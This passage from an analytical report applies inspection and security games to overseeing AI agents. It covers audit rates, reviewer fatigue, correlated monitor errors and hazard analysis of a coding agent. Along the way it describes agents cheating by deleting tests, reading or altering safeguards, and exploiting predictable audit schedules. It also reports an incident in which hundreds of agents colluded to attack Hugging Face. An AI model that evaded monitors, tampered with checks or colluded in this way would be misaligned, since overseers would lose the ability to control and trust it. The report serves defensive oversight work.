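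The flooding result suggests that a company can limit this problem by capping how fast its agents work or pausing them when the backlog grows. The Army center lacked this option because it could not control how many alerts an outsider sent. Slowing or pausing agents delays useful work, but it keeps the number of new alerts within the reviewers' capacity.

### Reviewers who tire

Tong and colleagues count an attack as caught whenever somebody reads one of its alerts, but people become less careful when they repeat a task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among people who repeatedly approve a coding agent's actions. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless.

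The company blog Hyrax reports a test in which Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89%, and its rate did not fall over time. The testers were approving individual commands, so specialists who investigate selected flags may do better. Users also reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions.

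Research on security analysts is less consistent. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) cites work that links false alerts to burnout, but also a study in which practitioners did not consider false alerts a main problem.

Fatigue affects both how many attacks reviewers catch and which alerts they should read. In the original example, reviewers who recognize fewer than two thirds of the attacks they read should spend all their time on data theft. At a recognition rate of 17%, the company's expected loss is about 10.5 units, versus 4.5 with perfect reviewers. At 5%, it is about 11.6, just below the 12 it would lose with no review.

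## Audits: how often to inspect an agent that may cheat

Reviewers who read only alerts never see the harmful actions that monitors miss. A company can also *audit* an agent by inspecting a random sample of its work, whether or not anything looks wrong. An audit can catch a harmful action, and the prospect of being audited may keep an agent from trying one. In most of the games so far, the attacker always attacks. In an *inspection game*, the player being inspected can also choose to behave well, and cheating carries a penalty.

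### The inspection game

On each task, the agent either complies or cheats, for example by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. The company either inspects the work or accepts it. If the agent cheats and the company doesn't inspect, the agent gains *b* and the company loses *L*. An inspection costs the company *k*. Suppose for now that an inspection always reveals cheating in time to prevent the loss, and that the agent then receives a penalty *F*. Each cell lists the company's payoff and then the agent's.

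| | Agent complies | Agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Company inspects | −*k*, 0 | −*k*, −*F* |
| Company does not inspect | 0, 0 | −*L*, *b* |

If an inspection costs less than the loss it prevents, no pair of fixed choices is stable. When the agent complies, the company saves money by not inspecting. The agent then gains by cheating, so the company inspects, and the agent goes back to complying. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random.

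If the company inspects with probability *y*, cheating pays the agent (1 − *y*)*b* − *yF* on average, while complying pays zero. The two are equal when

*y* = *b*/(*b* + *F*).

If the agent cheats with probability *x*, an inspection saves the company *xL* on average and costs *k*. The company is indifferent when

*x* = *k*/*L*.

Suppose the agent gains 1 unit by cheating undetected and loses 4 if caught, while the company loses 1 unit for each inspection and 10 for each successful cheat. In equilibrium, the company inspects one task in five, and the agent cheats on one in ten. Each rate leaves the other player indifferent between its two options, so the rate of cheating depends only on the company's payoffs. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the same result for citizens and police, with a crime rate that depends only on the cost of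 an inspection and the inspector's benefit from catching a criminal.

Real inspections miss some cheating. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds a parameter for inspection efficiency, and both cheating and inspection still occur in equilibrium. If an inspection catches a fraction *d* of cheats, both formulas above need to be divided by *d*. When *d* is one half, the company inspects two tasks in five and the agent cheats on one in five. When *d* is below one fifth, cheating remains profitable even if the company inspects every task.

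### Why a higher penalty may change nothing

Suppose the company raises the penalty from 4 to 9. The equilibrium inspection rate falls from one in five to one in ten, but the agent still cheats on one task in ten, because *k* and *L* have not changed. If the company kept inspecting at the old rate, the agent would stop cheating. Inspections would then find nothing, so the company would cut them back until cheating was worthwhile again. Halving the cost of an inspection to 0.5 does reduce cheating, from one task in ten to one in twenty.

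This contradicts the usual economic account of crime, set out by Gary Becker in 1968, in which offenders weigh their gain against the probability and severity of punishment, so a harsher penalty deters them. Becker's offender faces a fixed probability of detection, whereas the inspector in this game adjusts it. The paradox also depends on perfectly rational players who deliberately randomize to keep each other indifferent. *Finite Population Dynamics* replaces them with populations that adapt over time and argues that this resolves the paradox.

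A company can also escape the paradox by committing to an inspection rate, as the airport police did with their patrols. If it inspects slightly more than one task in five and the agent knows this, the agent does best by always complying. The company then loses about 0.2 units per task to inspections and nothing to cheating, compared with an average loss of 1 unit per task without commitment. A higher penalty reduces the loss once the company has committed. At *F* = 9, it can prevent cheating by inspecting just over one task in ten, which lowers the loss to about 0.1 units per task.

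The commitment is hard to keep because audits that deter cheating find nothing. A manager who sees months of clean results will be tempted to give the reviewers other work. A published audit rate might help, since the California and New York laws hold developers to the plans they publish.

An inspector who uses up a fixed quota of inspections early leaves later work unguarded. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyzes the case where there are fewer inspections than periods to cover. As long as some inspections remain, but not enough for every remaining period, the inspector's best plan is to decide at random in each period whether to inspect.

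### Training a solver and an auditor together

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to training language models. A *solver* answers a question, and an *auditor* decides whether to challenge the answer. The solver gets an extra benefit Ω from a persuasive but wrong answer, and an audit that catches it cuts the solver's reward from *r*<sub>A</sub> to *r*<sub>M</sub>. The equilibrium audit rate is Ω/(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>). This equals *b*/(*b* + *F*) with *b* = Ω and *F* = *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub> − Ω, because a caught solver loses the difference in reward but keeps Ω.

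The share of good answers again depends only on the auditor's payoffs:

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

If a catch is worth 10, an audit costs 1 and false alarms carry no extra penalty, 90% of answers are good. If the auditor also loses 2 for each false alarm, it audits less readily and the share of good answers falls to 75%. A company that penalizes its reviewers for raising false alarms could therefore see more cheating.

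Agarwal and colleagues point out that training will not generally settle at this equilibrium, so they let a controller change the rewards during training. It chooses among eight sets of rewards, favoring those that have worked well while still trying those whose effect is uncertain.

In the experiment, both players were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters. The solver either wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor either accepted the program or wrote a test to try to expose an error in it. The controller's goal ranked correct answers highest, refusals next, and wrong answers that the auditor missed lowest.

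| Training method | Wrong answers as a share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, simple fixed rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, detailed fixed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Changing the rewards cut wrong answers by 52% compared with the best alternative. On 400 problems from a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the solver trained this way answered 56.75% incorrectly, compared with 84% for the solver trained with simple fixed rewards. It did better partly because it declined to answer more often, and it solved fewer of these problems than the fixed-reward solver. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

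The wrong programs were ordinary errors, and tests could identify them reliably. Agarwal and colleagues also use "incentive" narrowly, to mean a training signal that makes a behavior more likely. The solver does not need to know that an auditor exists. The experiment is therefore evidence that audits can shape a model during training, but not that they would deter a finished model with aims of its own.

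### When many agents cheat together

An audit policy that works when a few people cheat can fail when everyone does. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem in benefit claims. Each applicant belongs to a category that determines the correct payment but may claim to belong to a higher one. The agency commits to an audit rate for each kind of claim and penalizes applicants it catches lying.

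Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 900 are entitled to a payment of 2 and 100 to a payment of 3. The penalty for a false claim is 4, and the agency can carry out 240 audits. If everyone is honest, the agency can check all 100 higher claims, so nobody gains by lying. But if all 1,000 people claim the higher payment, each faces a 24% chance of an audit. A false claim then pays 3 − 0.24 × 4 = 2.04 on average, which is more than the 2 from an honest claim. Both outcomes are equilibria, because nobody can gain in either one by changing only their own claim.

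Das and colleagues judge each policy by its worst equilibrium. This is the opposite of the assumption in the airport games, where an indifferent attacker does whatever suits the defender. Under the stricter standard, the agency needs more than

(number of applicants) × (highest payment − next-highest payment) / (penalty for falsely claiming the highest)

audits. At or below this budget, 250 audits in the example, everyone claiming the highest payment is an equilibrium under any audit policy. With 260 audits, the chance of an audit would be 26% even if everyone claimed the higher payment, and a false claim would pay only 1.96. People entitled to 2 would start to report honestly, which would leave more audits for each remaining false claim.

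The standard also makes it risky to audit at exactly the rate that leaves applicants indifferent. In one of the paper's examples, the agency's payoff at that threshold is only 0.25, because all the indifferent applicants might lie. Slightly more auditing makes everyone honest and raises the payoff to almost 1.875. No rate is optimal, because any rate above the threshold could be lowered slightly to save a little more. The agency should stay safely above the threshold, even though this slightly lowers its payoff.

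Finding a good policy is fast even with many categories. Applicants entitled to little are the first to lie, so the agency only has to consider the category at which applicants start telling the truth and which claim the liars will make. For each combination, the algorithm uses as few audits as possible to make that false claim slightly more attractive than the others, then calculates the result. The number of policies to compare grows with the square of the number of categories, reaching roughly 40,000 for 200 categories. Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty never hurts an agency that can commit. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve its audit rates without changing anyone's behavior.

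The results come from proofs and simulations that assume a very large population and audits that always reveal a lie. The worst equilibrium is more plausible for copies of one AI model than for people who have never met, because the copies could all respond to an audit rule in the same way without communicating. A company might therefore set its audit budget for the case in which every copy cheats.

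### Repeating an audit

Even a modest audit can find a lasting fault if auditors repeat it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the faults in those it inspects. The chance of catching a given fault in one year is 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32. The chance of missing it three times is 0.68³, or about 0.314, so the chance of catching it within three years is 0.686. In general, the chance of catching a fault within *c* audits is

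1 − (1 − *dm*/*n*)^*c*,

where *m* is the number of controls the auditor inspects out of *n*. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend improving the detection rate or choosing the controls better instead of hiring more auditors. But *d* and *m* appear only as a product, so inspecting 10 controls would help as much as detecting every fault in 8. The better choice depends on which costs less.

The formula assumes that audits are independent. If the audit method can never reveal 20% of faults, repeating the audit doesn't help catch them. The chance of catching a given fault within three years is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.6³) = 0.627, and more audits can never raise it above 0.8.

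The auditor can raise the chance of catching a random fault to 0.832 by rotating through the controls so that each gets at least one inspection in three years. But an agent that knows the rotation can put a fault in a control just after an inspection and remove it before the next one. Random selection catches fewer accidental faults, but the agent never knows when a control is safe from inspection.

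Repeated audits also make deterrence easier. If an agent gains from a fault by escaping one audit, a 32% chance of detection deters it only if the penalty is more than 2.1 times the gain. If it must escape three audits in a row to gain, the penalty can be less than half the gain. However, a fault found only at the third audit may already have done two years of damage.

### Whether a penalty matters to a model

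All these calculations require a penalty that the agent wants to avoid. A company can shut down a model, retrain it or restrict its access, but these are penalties only if they obstruct something the model is trying to achieve. If the penalty *F* is zero, *b*/(*b* + *F*) equals 1, and the agent gains by cheating unless the company inspects everything. Shutdown could deter a model with long-term aims, because the model would lose later chances to pursue them. It would be a much weaker deterrent if the company planned to replace the model next month anyway.

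A company can lose a lot by relying on a penalty that does not deter the agent. In the first example, the company inspects just over one task in five and expects to lose 0.2 units per task. If the agent does not care about the penalty, it cheats on every task. Inspections then stop only about a fifth of the cheating, and the company's expected loss rises to about 8.2 units per task, compared with 1 unit if it inspected every task.

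Some language models appear to weigh penalties, at least those that fall on someone else. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the role of a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to use certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200. An uncertified supplier charged $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash followed the rule every time when the instructions didn't mention enforcement, but 34% of the time when they said that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. When they said that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, it again complied every time. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the rule with or without the small fine.

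Telling an agent about a weak audit can therefore be worse than telling it nothing, because the agent may treat a small expected fine as the price of breaking the rule. But the company, not the model, would have paid the fine. Okamoto and colleagues show that some models weigh costs and benefits on behalf of the company they serve, which is different from caring about their own shutdown.

A model also has to understand what an audit rule implies. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between honest and misleading reports. When the researchers listed each report's expected payoff, the models nearly always chose the report with the highest one. When the models saw only the audit rule, they chose the honest report much less often, even if it had the highest expected payoff. So announcing an audit rate may do little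 to deter a model that does not work out how the rate affects its payoffs.

Threats aimed at the model itself have had less predictable effects. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language models doing audit work with messages that hinted at career rewards or a threat to their employment. The rewards never made them more likely to give in to the pressure. Models with unpublished weights almost always recognized the threat and usually escalated it. This shows that they understood the message, but not that they valued keeping the job. The threat also pressured them to commit misconduct, so they may have escalated it simply to follow professional standards.

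Penalties during training work differently, because they change the model whether or not it cares about them. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score well with an automated grader that it could learn to exploit. In random audits, they replaced the grader's score with that of stricter graders and deducted a fine if the original score was much too high. They varied the audit rate but kept the expected fine constant, so Becker's theory predicts equal deterrence at every rate.

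Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. With audits of 20% of answers, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 71.4% of the time. With audits of 2% and a fine ten times as large, they preferred them 67.2% of the time, barely above the 66.6% without audits. Wang and colleagues suggest this is partly because rare, very large fines make training erratic. They also found slight signs that a model learned to stay just below the threshold of a predictable audit rule, although the difference from random audits could be due to chance. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

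A company can therefore use audits to improve training, but it has little reason to assume that they will deter a hostile model after deployment. The cautious choice is to set *F* to zero and value each inspection only by the harm it prevents. Catching a cheat would still be useful because the company could then shut down the model and prevent further harm.

### An agent that asks for oversight

A cooperative agent could greatly reduce the work of inspection by flagging its own risky actions. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an agent that either acts alone ("play") or requests oversight ("ask"), while a human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it.

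| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Agent's action goes ahead | Agent's action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Agent's action goes ahead | Human can change the action or shut the agent down |

The main theorem is that, under certain conditions, if an agent benefits from switching from asking to playing, the switch cannot make the human worse off. The agent could then be free to seek more autonomy whenever doing so benefits it.

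The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the game is a *Markov potential game*, in which a single shared function rises or falls by exactly as much as any player gains or loses by changing their own behavior. So if the agent gains by playing instead of asking, the shared function rises. The human's payoff equals this function plus a separate term that depends on the agent's behavior. The second assumption is that this term does not fall when the agent asks less often, which rules out a human who benefits from the requests themselves. Under both assumptions, the human's total payoff cannot fall when the agent gains by playing.

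The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, with deductions for unsafe actions, requests and oversight. The theorem is then true almost by definition, because anything that benefits the agent benefits the human equally. Overman and Bayati derive a weaker guarantee for rewards that differ slightly. If each player's private reward is at most 0.1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the human could lose up to 40 units. One of their experiments deducts 50 for an unsafe action, so even small differences between the rewards can remove most of the protection.

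Their main experiment used two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and the other as the human. They trained both with the shared reward on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, then tested them on 30 new tasks. The agent asked for oversight at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The simulated human provided it at nearly all the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones. This suggests that models can learn when to ask for oversight, provided the training reward identifies the dangerous steps. Real human overseers might be slower or less consistent.

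Overman and Bayati describe their agent as cooperative and deliberately give the human no power to intervene when it acts without asking. A hostile agent could take a harmful action without asking first, and its requests would then draw reviewers to harmless work. A company could use requests to direct the part of its review budget meant for honest mistakes, and spend the rest on random audits of actions the agent took without asking.

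## A 2026 proposal to plan AI oversight as a security game

Milind Tambe, whose research group built the patrol programs for the Los Angeles airport, the air marshals and the Coast Guard, has since joined a proposal to apply the same mathematics to AI oversight. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) describes three places where a developer has too few checks to cover everything and could use a security game to decide where to place them. The paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments or solved games. It cites an estimate that earlier security games saved the US government more than $100 million, but that estimate is for physical patrols.

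### Three uses for the game

| | Training data | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Developer checking its data | Organization auditing a model | Company running several models |
| Attacker | People who corrupt the data | Someone exploiting lightly checked areas, or plain uncertainty about where failures lie | Malicious inputs, or chance failures |
| Targets | Data samples and the people who supply them | Domains such as coding, medicine and law | Tasks or whole domains |
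| Resources | Human checks and weaker models | Human experts, weaker models and teams of agents | Models that differ in ability, cost and reliability |

Developers train models partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1% to 5% of these judgments can noticeably change a model's behavior. They propose that the developer commit to a partly random audit rule, with extra checks on the samples likely to influence the model most. To set the game's payoffs, the developer would have to estimate how much each sample could harm the model, despite noise, changing data and colluding annotators. Attackers may also learn part of the audit pattern. The game assumes a very strong attacker, so what it guarantees against weaker ones is an open question.

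For evaluation, the game would assign reviewers to the domains where they test the model. Setting the payoffs is difficult because they must reflect rare disasters instead of average error, and because both models and attackers keep changing. Human experts, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and no common framework covers them all. Many tasks also combine several steps, so it is unclear what counts as one target. There are too few records of past attacks on models to show reliably how attackers choose targets.

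In deployment, the defender decides which model handles which task. A plan would have to work in real time, and the defender would have to learn each model's weaknesses along the way. The list of possible tasks is open-ended, and some failures are subtle, delayed or caused by several models interacting.

For evaluation and deployment, the "attacker" may just be chance, which changes the best plan, as it did for the repository and the training data. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found the same difference in a more general model, where a defender should concentrate resources on priority sites against chance but spread them against a strategic adversary.

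### From human attackers to the model itself

Kim and colleagues focus on people and institutions. They argue that existing safety methods treat trainers, annotators, auditors and developers as harmless and passive, although each has incentives and may break the rules. They explicitly avoid attributing agency to the model. Yet their list of possible attackers includes "worst-case failure modes", and they mention experiments in which models appeared to scheme or to underperform on purpose. An analyst could therefore cast the model as the attacker, but several assumptions of the standard game would then fail, and the proposal does not work out what would change.

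### An attacker that can read the plans

OpenAI's internal coding agents can inspect the documents and code behind safeguards and in some cases try to alter them, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The standard game already assumes the attacker knows how often a guard covers each target, so an agent that learns only those frequencies doesn't weaken the plan. An agent that also learns where the guards are at that moment does weaken it.

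*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two guards and four targets. The attacker's payoffs are the negatives of the defender's.

| | Guard present | No guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on A or B | 1 | −2 |
| Attack on C or D | 2 | −1 |

With no leak, the defender does best by covering A and B two thirds of the time each and C and D one third each, and averages 0. Now suppose the attacker can see whether a guard is at A. If the guards always move as a pair, covering either A and B or C and D, the attacker can work out both positions by looking at A, and the defender's average falls to −4/3. The defender does best by keeping one guard at A permanently and sending the other to B five ninths of the time and to C and D two ninths each. The attacker then learns nothing by looking at A, and the defender averages −1/3.

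This extension fixes the model when only a few targets can leak. With many leaky targets, finding the best plan is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method is fast for every large game. The extension also can't help if an agent can read the whole review schedule, because the agent then knows what will be reviewed. The company would have to make the random draw somewhere the agent can't access.

Security games also assume that only the defender sets the coverage, which is false if the agent can alter a safeguard. A company could represent this by listing the safeguard's code as a target, with a loss that reflects everything the safeguard protects.

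### Many copies and many attempts

In the standard game, one attacker strikes one target once, but an attacker made up of many copies can strike many targets at the same time. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes cooperated during the July 2026 incident, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

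Korzhyk and colleagues extend the game to simultaneous attacks and show that the best coverage can change completely. In one example, a defender has one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 from an unguarded attack on the first target and 2 from an unguarded attack on the second, and a guard prevents the whole loss. An attacker with one attack always prefers the first target, guarded or not, so the guard belongs there. An attacker with two attacks strikes both targets whatever the defender does, so the guard should move to the second target, where it prevents a loss of 2 instead of 1.

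That example adds the losses together, but losing both a database and its backup does far more harm than the two losses counted separately. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) covers cases like this. According to *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016), finding the defender's best plan is NP-hard once the attacker can strike several targets. A computer can often solve small cases exactly, so this difficulty matters less to a company with ten targets than to an air marshal service with thousands of flights.

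An agent can also spread its attempts over weeks or wait for a better moment. Game theorists have partly dealt with this. Tong and colleagues' alert game lets the attacker try again in every period, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on attackers who give up some of their payoff to conduct surveillance and choose when to strike. That penalty may do little to restrain a coding agent, though, because reading code and documents is part of its job.

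The larger gap is in the data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, so a company has no standard test for estimating how often it would detect them. The survey also argues that a safeguard on one layer of an agent system, such as its tools, cannot detect an attack confined to another, such as its memory. High coverage of an agent's commands may therefore be little evidence that a company would detect slow attacks on other layers.

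### Monitors that resemble the agent

The standard game assumes that a guard has a fixed chance of stopping an attack, regardless of who the attacker is or what the other guards miss. A monitor built on a model similar to the agent may not fit this assumption. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI used one of its own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to review its coding agents' sessions.

Language models do share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models. A model used to grade others tended to overrate weaker models, especially those from its own company, because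 it marked shared mistakes as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Adding more monitors therefore helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had panels of models judge which of two answers was better. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, the panel provides roughly as much information as

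*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Ten judges built on small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56 and they counted as only 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

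Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as those from one company, so buying monitors from several companies did not help much. Mixing strong and weak models worked better. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But a majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven, so a company should not give up much accuracy for variety.

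These experiments measured unintentional mistakes in judging the quality of answers. None tested whether a monitor misses harmful actions by an agent similar to it, and an agent that knew the monitor's weak points could exploit them. The simplest fix is for a company to run the same harmful test actions past all its safeguards, measure the share that gets past every one, and use that joint rate in the game instead of multiplying the separate rates.

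### Unknown goals, or none that conflict

Unless the game is zero-sum, the defender has to know what the attacker wants. The usual way to handle uncertainty about this is a *Bayesian game*, which lists several types of attacker with a probability for each, as ARMOR could do for the airport police. Korzhyk and colleagues warn that the known algorithms for Bayesian games are practical only for small ones. A company with a dozen targets could probably manage the computation, but it would struggle to list the attacker types. Police can study past terrorists, but nobody has a reliable list of the goals a model might have picked up in training, let alone their probabilities. A model with harmful goals could also behave like a harmless type.

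The AI agent may be harmless. The standard security game doesn't allow for an attacker who never attacks, although the inspection games do. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, model a closer case, in which a government protects several targets without knowing whether its opponent is strategic. Adding this uncertainty fixes the structure of the game, but the company still has to estimate how likely it is to face an adversary.

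### For and against planning for the worst

A company can avoid guessing an AI model's goals by assuming that it will try to do the company as much harm as possible. The game is then zero-sum, so the company only has to estimate its own losses. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, an attacker finds three targets equally attractive, but the defender gains more from catching the attacker at some than at others. A defender who wants to limit the attacker's gain covers each target a third of the time. One who wants the highest guaranteed payoff for itself covers them 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time. If the rest of the game is modeled correctly, this second defender gets at least the guaranteed payoff, whatever the attacker's aims.

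This guarantee is the main reason to plan for the worst case. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) argues that a defender who overestimates the attacker may defend less effectively, but the damage won't exceed what the model predicts. If the defender relies on a weakness that the attacker doesn't have, the damage can be far worse than predicted. The paper also warns that treating a game as zero-sum when it isn't can lead to unexpected damage. This can happen if the simplification misstates the defender's own losses, but not if it only changes the attacker's assumed goals.

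Rios and Rios Insua review a related dispute about how to analyze terrorism risk. Some analysts defend ordinary risk analysis, which assigns a probability to each attack. Critics object that it treats an intelligent opponent's choices like random events. That objection applies to an AI model only if the model actually chooses its actions as an intelligent opponent would.

Some evidence suggests that an AI agent often would not act like a calculating enemy. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and divided their errors into bias and variance. *Bias* is the consistent part, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and *variance* is the part that changes between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance, both in coding tasks and in questions about safety.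 Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but often less consistent on hard ones, although the trend on hard questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, a company that plans only for a calculating enemy will spend much of its oversight budget defending against attacks no model would attempt, and will have less left for catching common mistakes.

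The study used models from 2025 and tasks with known right answers, and a high share of variance does not rule out a rare but determined attack. The July 2026 incident is contrary evidence, since hundreds of agents pursued a common project for days. But their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how an evaluation scored them, so they too would be poorly described as an enemy trying to do the company as much damage as possible. A worst-case plan could have left the scoring system thinly guarded, because any one attack there would do the company little harm.

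A company can choose a plan between the extremes. In the example of the repository and the training data, the worst-case plan puts the reviewer in the repository a quarter of the time, for an expected loss of 3 per accident and 3 per attack. If the company can tolerate an expected loss of 6 per attack, it can put the reviewer there half the time, which lowers the expected loss per accident to 2.4. The company can make this choice without estimating how likely an attack is, but it has to decide how large a loss it could tolerate.

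## A coding agent at an AI company: hazard analysis without probabilities

Before a company can solve a security game, it needs a list of targets and an estimate of how well each safeguard works. Carlucci, Fillingham, Walpole and Kryś worked on this earlier stage in their 2026 hazard analysis of a coding agent. They looked for ways a company could lose control of the agent even with sensible safeguards in place, but did not estimate how likely each one was. Other researchers argue that such estimates are possible and worth making.

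### The company and its safeguards

Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic, hypothetical company based on current law and documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This company restricts access to model weights and logs what its agents do. Automated monitors flag suspicious activity, and people read a small share of the flags. A person normally reviews agent-written code before it enters the shared codebase and approves any command outside a permitted list. At least some agents run in sandboxes. Employees can report worrying behavior, and a team investigates.

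In the hazard analysis, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to the company's code, infrastructure, testing or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. Some researchers reserve the term for a permanent loss. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses it when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The time limit in the first definition matters for placing safeguards, because if reviewers would find a harmful change next week but the damage happens tomorrow, the company has already lost control of that change.

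### Responsibilities with no named holder

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a way to check a system's design using a document that describes how the system should run. For each action that keeps the system safe, the analyst records which person or program takes it, what it affects and what feedback that person or program gets, and counts any blank entry as a finding.

AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from their public sources. Their model has 21 entries, which produced about 50 findings about missing or inconsistent elements. Four actions have no named holder:

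- maintaining the policy on what the model can access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarizing it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model that the company no longer trusts
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The public documents describe sandboxes and command restrictions in some detail, but they do not identify who decides what these should allow. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may not notice that permissions have become too loose overall.

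Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named executive can authorize temporary use of a model before a full audit, but that nobody has a matching power to cut back its use. This is partly contradicted by their own analysis, in which the same executive can restrict deployment as part of broader decisions about scaling. The clearer gap is that the documents do not specify who can pause a model already in use.

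A company may have people in all these roles without naming them publicly, so the findings cover what outsiders can check and do not show that anyone is neglecting the work. But California's SB 53 requires the risk assessments and incident reports, so outsiders have good reason to ask who is responsible for them.

### Interventions that come too late

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a matter of keeping a system within limits. It has four steps:

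1. List the losses that the company wants to avoid and the *hazards*, or dangerous states, that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives.
3. Work out how each control action could become unsafe. Someone might fail to take it, take it when they shouldn't, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
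4. Look for scenarios that would cause each unsafe action.

Mylius (2025) notes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that analysts can do this analysis while designing a system or once it is in use. Carlucci and colleagues map three controllers: the engineer who gives the agent work, a safety and security team, and the agent, which changes the codebase. They identify eight hazards, and the table traces one of them, a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's abilities.

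| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | The company loses its intellectual property or control of its code and infrastructure |
| Hazard | The safeguards do not match what the model can do or how independently it works |
| Constraint: prevent | Safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities and independence |
| Constraint: correct | If they fall short, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model |
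| Constraint: recover | If harm follows, the company must halt the model, audit what it did, repair the damage and test the safeguards before restarting |
| Unsafe control action | The safety team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output |
| Scenario: slow procedure | The team knows it should act, but internal approval takes too long |
| Scenario: slow feedback | Evidence of the problem exists, but it reaches the team late or never |

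In either scenario, the harm can happen even if the monitor works, the team makes the right decision and the stop command functions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies timing errors as a particular challenge because an AI can act much faster than the people controlling it.

The two scenarios need different remedies. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person began looking at the alert, so a faster monitor would have saved little time. In other cases, most of the delay comes before anyone sees an alert. Suppose a monitor reads sessions only after they end, and a person sees its alerts 30 minutes later. If the agent does something harmful in the first minute of an eight-hour session, nobody will look at it for about eight and a half hours.

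Another of the eight hazards is that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect and stop harm. This hazard seems to fit the late stop command at least as well, although the study does not link the two. The hazard's constraint supports slowing the agent, as with a flooded alert queue, or holding back its output until oversight catches up.

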